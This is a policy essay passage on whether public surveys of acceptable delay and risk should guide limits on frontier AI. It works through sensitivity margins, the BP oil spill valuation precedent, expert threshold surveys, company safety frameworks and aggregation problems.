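Suppose a survey finds that people would accept up to 10 years of delay for each percentage point cut from the chance of an AI catastrophe. A government is considering a rule that would delay more capable systems by 2 years and cut the chance by half a percentage point. The public would accept up to 5 years of delay for that cut, so the survey supports the rule.

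The government can then work out how wrong the survey would have to be to change the decision:

margin = (tradeoff rate × cut in risk) / delay = (10 × 0.5) / 2 = 2.5

If the true rate were 4 years per point, the cut in risk would be worth exactly 2 years of delay. The rule therefore fails only if the survey overstates the rate by more than a factor of 2.5. A rule with the same effect on risk but a 4-year delay would also pass at the surveyed rate, but it would fail if the survey overstated that rate by more than a factor of 1.25.

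The next table applies errors from earlier research to the 2-year rule. The first four rows use ratios of hypothetical to real payments. The last row uses the gap between the values business students gave a keyboard after seeing high and low random numbers, and assumes that the low number would have produced the right answer.

| Size of error | Overstatement | Corrected value of the half-point cut | Does the rule pass? |
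|---|---|---|---|
| Median in the 2020 review of hypothetical bias | 1.41 | 3.5 years | Yes |
| Mean in the same review | 2.11 | 2.4 years | Yes |
| Mean in the 2005 review | 2.60 | 1.9 years | No |
| Level that about one comparison in ten reached | 4 | 1.25 years | No |
| Anchoring in the keyboard experiment | 3.5 | 1.4 years | No |

The rule holds under a typical error but not under a large one. These ratios come from studies of money payments, and nobody knows whether people exaggerate their patience as much as their generosity, so the table shows how much error the rule can tolerate but can't be used to correct the survey's estimate. Errors also multiply, so if the survey overstates the rate by a factor of 1.41 and the government's experts overstate the cut in risk by a factor of 2, the combined error is a factor of 2.8 and the rule fails.

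Scope neglect can bias the result in either direction, depending on the size of the risk cut in the survey. Suppose the scope elasticity is 0.5. If people accepted a 10-year delay for a one-point cut, they would accept about 7 years for half a point, rather than the 5 years that the simple calculation gives, so the rule would pass more easily. If they instead accepted six months for a twentieth of a point, which is also 10 years per point, they would accept only about 1.6 years for half a point, and the rule would fail.

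A government can avoid this problem by asking about the rule it has in mind. If most people would accept a 2-year delay for a half-point cut, the government doesn't need a rate. But it would need another survey if the rule changed much.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version of the same idea, called robust decision making. Planners who deal with climate change and natural disasters use it to test each option against many plausible futures and several measures of success. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify, but note that the alternatives remain largely untested for frontier AI.

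### Why the probability has to come from elsewhere

The half-point cut in the example was an assumption. A survey can measure what people would give up for a cut of that size, but it can't show whether the rule would achieve it. People know their own values better than anyone else does, but most have no special knowledge of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

The choice of source for the probability can matter more than any error in the tradeoff rate. Suppose a rule removes a tenth of the risk, whatever the risk is, and people would accept 10 years of delay per point:

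| Source of the estimate | Risk before 2100 | Cut in risk | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expert estimate cited with the SARA survey | 2% | 0.2 points | 2 years |
| Highest expert estimate cited there | 12% | 1.2 points | 12 years |
| Average answer of US adults in June 2023 | 26% | 2.6 points | 26 years |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the Americans were asked about extinction and the experts' estimates cover catastrophes more broadly. But the experts' estimates alone differ by a factor of six, and a better survey of preferences would not reduce that disagreement.

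If a government used the public's own estimate of the danger, a frightening film could raise that estimate and justify a much longer delay, even if the danger hadn't changed. The estimate also depends heavily on how pollsters ask for it.

The public could still help decide what to do when experts disagree about a risk. If some experts estimate it at 2% and others at 12%, planning for the higher figure means a longer delay that may prove unnecessary, while planning for the lower one means a greater chance of doing too little. A survey could describe both mistakes and ask people which they would rather risk.

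### A precedent from the BP oil spill

The US government has already paid for a survey to value a disaster of national importance. NOAA commissioned it after BP's Deepwater Horizon well spilled oil into the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, as part of its damage assessment under the Oil Pollution Act (study co-author Kerry Smith, in *Value of damage caused by BP oil spill*, W. P. Carey School of Business, 2017). Richard Bishop and 19 co-authors published the results in Science in 2017, putting the damage to natural resources at $17.2 billion (Kiderra, *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion*, 2017).

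The survey described the Gulf before the spill, the harm the oil had done and a programme that would prevent similar harm in future. Respondents then voted for or against paying for the programme through a one-time tax, the amount of which the researchers varied at random. The average household would pay about $153, which across roughly 112 million households gives a total of about $17 billion. The design followed much of the advice from the dispute over the *Exxon Valdez*, including a single vote and a compulsory payment.

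Bishop and colleagues also gave some respondents a shorter list of injuries that left out harm to dolphins, deep-water corals and other wildlife. Those households would pay about $136. Including those injuries therefore raised the value by only about 12%, though there is no obvious way to judge how much it should have risen.

The survey did not determine what BP paid. In 2016 a court approved a settlement that provided up to $8.8 billion for natural resources, and the government agencies based their claim on the cost of restoring the Gulf. It is hard to know whether the survey influenced the negotiations.

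The same margin can be calculated here. The survey's total was nearly twice $8.8 billion, so it would support a payment of that size if the total was overstated by a typical 40%, but not if it was overstated by 100%.

People who answered the BP survey were valuing harm that had already happened once, and that scientists had measured in miles of marsh and numbers of dead birds. Respondents to an AI survey would have a harder task, because they would have to judge how much safer the world would be with a half-point cut in the chance of something unprecedented. The BP survey is therefore good evidence that a government can run a careful national valuation and publish a total, but weak evidence that the method would work for small probabilities of catastrophe.

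### How AI risk limits are set now

*Risk thresholds* state how likely and how severe a harm may be before it counts as too much. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts how such limits should work. Of the 379 experts they invited, 166 took part, rating up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for the statements most relevant to public preferences:

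| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Academic and research institutions should have input | 1.43 |
| AI companies should have input | 1.12 |
| The people most affected by the risks should have input | 1.04 |
| The public should have input | 0.66 |
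| Risk thresholds should rest on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Risk thresholds should rest on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Risk thresholds should rest on people's revealed preferences | −0.02 |

The experts favoured public input, but less strongly than input from AI companies. Input from "the people most affected" received noticeably more support than input from the public, although the two groups are largely the same for a catastrophe that could kill anyone.

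The questionnaire defined "expert opinion" as a survey of the level of risk that a diverse set of experts finds acceptable, which is a stated preference survey of experts. Schuett and colleagues did not offer a survey of the public as a basis for thresholds, so we can't tell from the results what respondents would have thought of one.

A public consultation also drew 45 participants through emails, LinkedIn and the website of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Eight stressed public consultation as a way to set thresholds, and 12 stressed expert assessment. But the participants included well-known AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Sara Hooker, and three had also taken the expert survey. An open consultation draws people who are already interested in the subject, so measuring what the public thinks requires a random sample.

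Neither of the two company frameworks examined here includes public preferences in its decision process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harms such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the company combines tests of the model, safety margins and an overall judgment of the evidence, and it may consult outside experts. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, so the procedure may have changed since.

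Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes reports explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and another senior official make the final decision. If the company's case depends heavily on other developers' models being dangerous anyway, its board and an oversight trust must also approve. Outside reviewers may comment on the reasoning, but the process doesn't include checking whether the public would accept the same risks for the same benefits.

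At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk "with input from trusted actors", as Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* notes. This doesn't require companies to use public surveys, since a company could count a survey as such input but could equally ask a few experts.

### Turning a public limit into a rule for one company

If a government survey found that most people would accept a total risk of 1% this century in return for AI's benefits, the government would still have to divide that risk among developers. If ten companies each released five dangerous systems, and the government split the limit equally among the releases, each could add only 0.02 percentage points of risk. Respondents who accepted 1% may have been imagining a single system or decision.

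Developers also measure risk differently from how surveys describe it. Ziosi and colleagues report that most developers use capability thresholds, which specify what a system can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, rather than how likely a disaster is. Someone would have to estimate how much each capability adds to the risk before a limit taken from a survey could guide a release. Koessler and colleagues argue that such estimates are too unreliable for risk thresholds to determine decisions by themselves, and would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

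Many developers also measure *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds to a baseline such as competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. If each of 20 releases adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk that existed before it, every developer can truthfully call its contribution small while the total reaches 2%, which is more than people who accepted a 1% total agreed to.

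For these reasons, a survey is more useful for challenging a proposed limit than for choosing one. If a developer claimed that the public would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe for large benefits, a result like SARA's, in which half of respondents refused, would be good grounds to demand more evidence. But it would not show whether the right limit was 0.5% or 0.01%.

### How the same answers can support different policies

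A government also has to decide how to combine people's answers. Suppose a survey perfectly measures the longest delay each person would accept for a half-point cut in risk:

| Share of the public | Longest acceptable delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 30% | 1 year |
| 35% | 3 years |
| 25% | 20 years |

The longest delay the government could approve depends on its rule:

| Rule | Longest delay |
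|---|---|
| The average (mean) answer | 6.35 years |
| A simple majority, which gives the median answer | 3 years |
| A two-thirds majority | 1 year |
| Unanimity | None |

A 5-year delay would pass if the government used the mean, although 75% of people would reject it. With 60% in favour, the 2-year rule would win a simple majority but not a two-thirds majority.

Cost-benefit analysis normally uses the mean because it reflects how strongly people feel. If a policy's winners gain more in total than its losers lose, the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still be better off. This argument works less well for delay, because people who would happily wait 20 years can't transfer their willingness to wait to someone who needs a new treatment next year.

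The mean also depends heavily on extreme answers. If the most patient quarter had named 50 years instead of 20, the mean would rise to about 14 years, while the median would stay at 3. Someone who would wait forever gives no finite number to average. Using money instead of years would give richer people more weight, because they can offer more.

The median and the simple majority agree here because the options differ only in the length of the delay. When policies differ in several ways, a majority may have no consistent ranking. Suppose the options are release now, a 2-year delay under the national government and a 10-year delay under an international body, and the public divides into three equal groups:

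| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants AI soon | Release now | National delay | International delay |
| Wants moderate caution | National delay | International delay | Release now |
| Wants a global solution or none | International delay | Release now | National delay |

Two thirds prefer release now to the national delay, two thirds prefer the national delay to the international one, and two thirds prefer the international delay to release now. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a cycle. If the government compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the option it considers last will win. Researchers can detect a cycle by asking about all three pairs. The AI Policy Institute did this for its three general policies and found no cycle, because standards beat both alternatives.

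### How much authority public answers should have

One argument for giving the public a say is that developers impose AI's risks on people who never agreed to them. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice and that the vast majority of people would reject it.

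Austin supports this with a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. The poll doesn't show which bad things people would accept for which benefits, a question that split the SARA respondents. Altman's claim is also about what people *should* accept, so a survey could show that most people disagree with him, but not that they are right.

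A survey can't provide consent in the usual sense. If 80% of people accept a risk, deployment still exposes the other 20% to it without their agreement. A doctor may not experiment on an unwilling patient even if most patients would agree to the experiment. Democracies do impose risks on minorities, but through elected governments that courts can restrain and voters can remove, and a survey has none of these safeguards.

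The argument that surveys can make decisions more legitimate is more modest, and therefore more convincing. Companies and campaigners already lobby governments, but most people who would bear the risk do not. A random sample gives these people's views the same weight as anyone else's. The government can still decide against those views, but it will know that it is doing so.

Some participants in Schuett and colleagues' research objected that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute usefully. That is a strong reason not to ask the public how dangerous a system is. The objection is weaker when the question is how much delay people would accept for a given cut in risk, since technical knowledge doesn't settle that. Experts may know more about AI, but their preferences could also be unusual, especially if their careers depend on its progress. Deliberation can help people understand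 what is at stake, but it gives the organisers more influence over what they hear.

Manipulation by sponsors is harder to deal with because a sponsor can shape the result without lying. In the earlier example, the public would accept 10 years of delay for a one-point cut, with a scope elasticity of 0.5. A safety group could ask about a 0.1-point cut, find that people would accept 3.2 years, and report a rate of 32 years per point. A developer could ask about a 10-point cut, find that people would accept 32 years, and report a rate of 3.2 years per point. The 2-year rule would easily pass at the first rate and fail at the second. Having both sides approve the questions in advance, as the NOAA panel suggested, would help prevent this.

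No national survey covers everyone an AI catastrophe could harm. Australia, where SARA took place, has about 0.3% of the world's population. A delay could also harm people abroad, such as patients in countries that most need cheaper medical care. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. This would address the coverage problem, but governments would still have to agree to follow the assembly's recommendations, and a worldwide majority could overrule countries that wanted more caution.

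People who are not yet born cannot take surveys, so their interests count only if respondents think of them. In the study by Schubert and colleagues, a reminder about long-term consequences roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. Whoever writes the survey therefore partly decides how much weight future generations receive.

These objections justify limiting the public's authority, but not leaving the decision to developers, who are no better at representing foreigners or future generations and have money at stake. A reasonable compromise is to hold back a release that the public clearly refuses until the government has publicly justified overriding that refusal, and to treat public acceptance as necessary but not sufficient for release. This favours caution, and people could die if a delay postpones treatments that would have saved them. But a government can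 end a delay early if it proves too long, whereas extinction is permanent.
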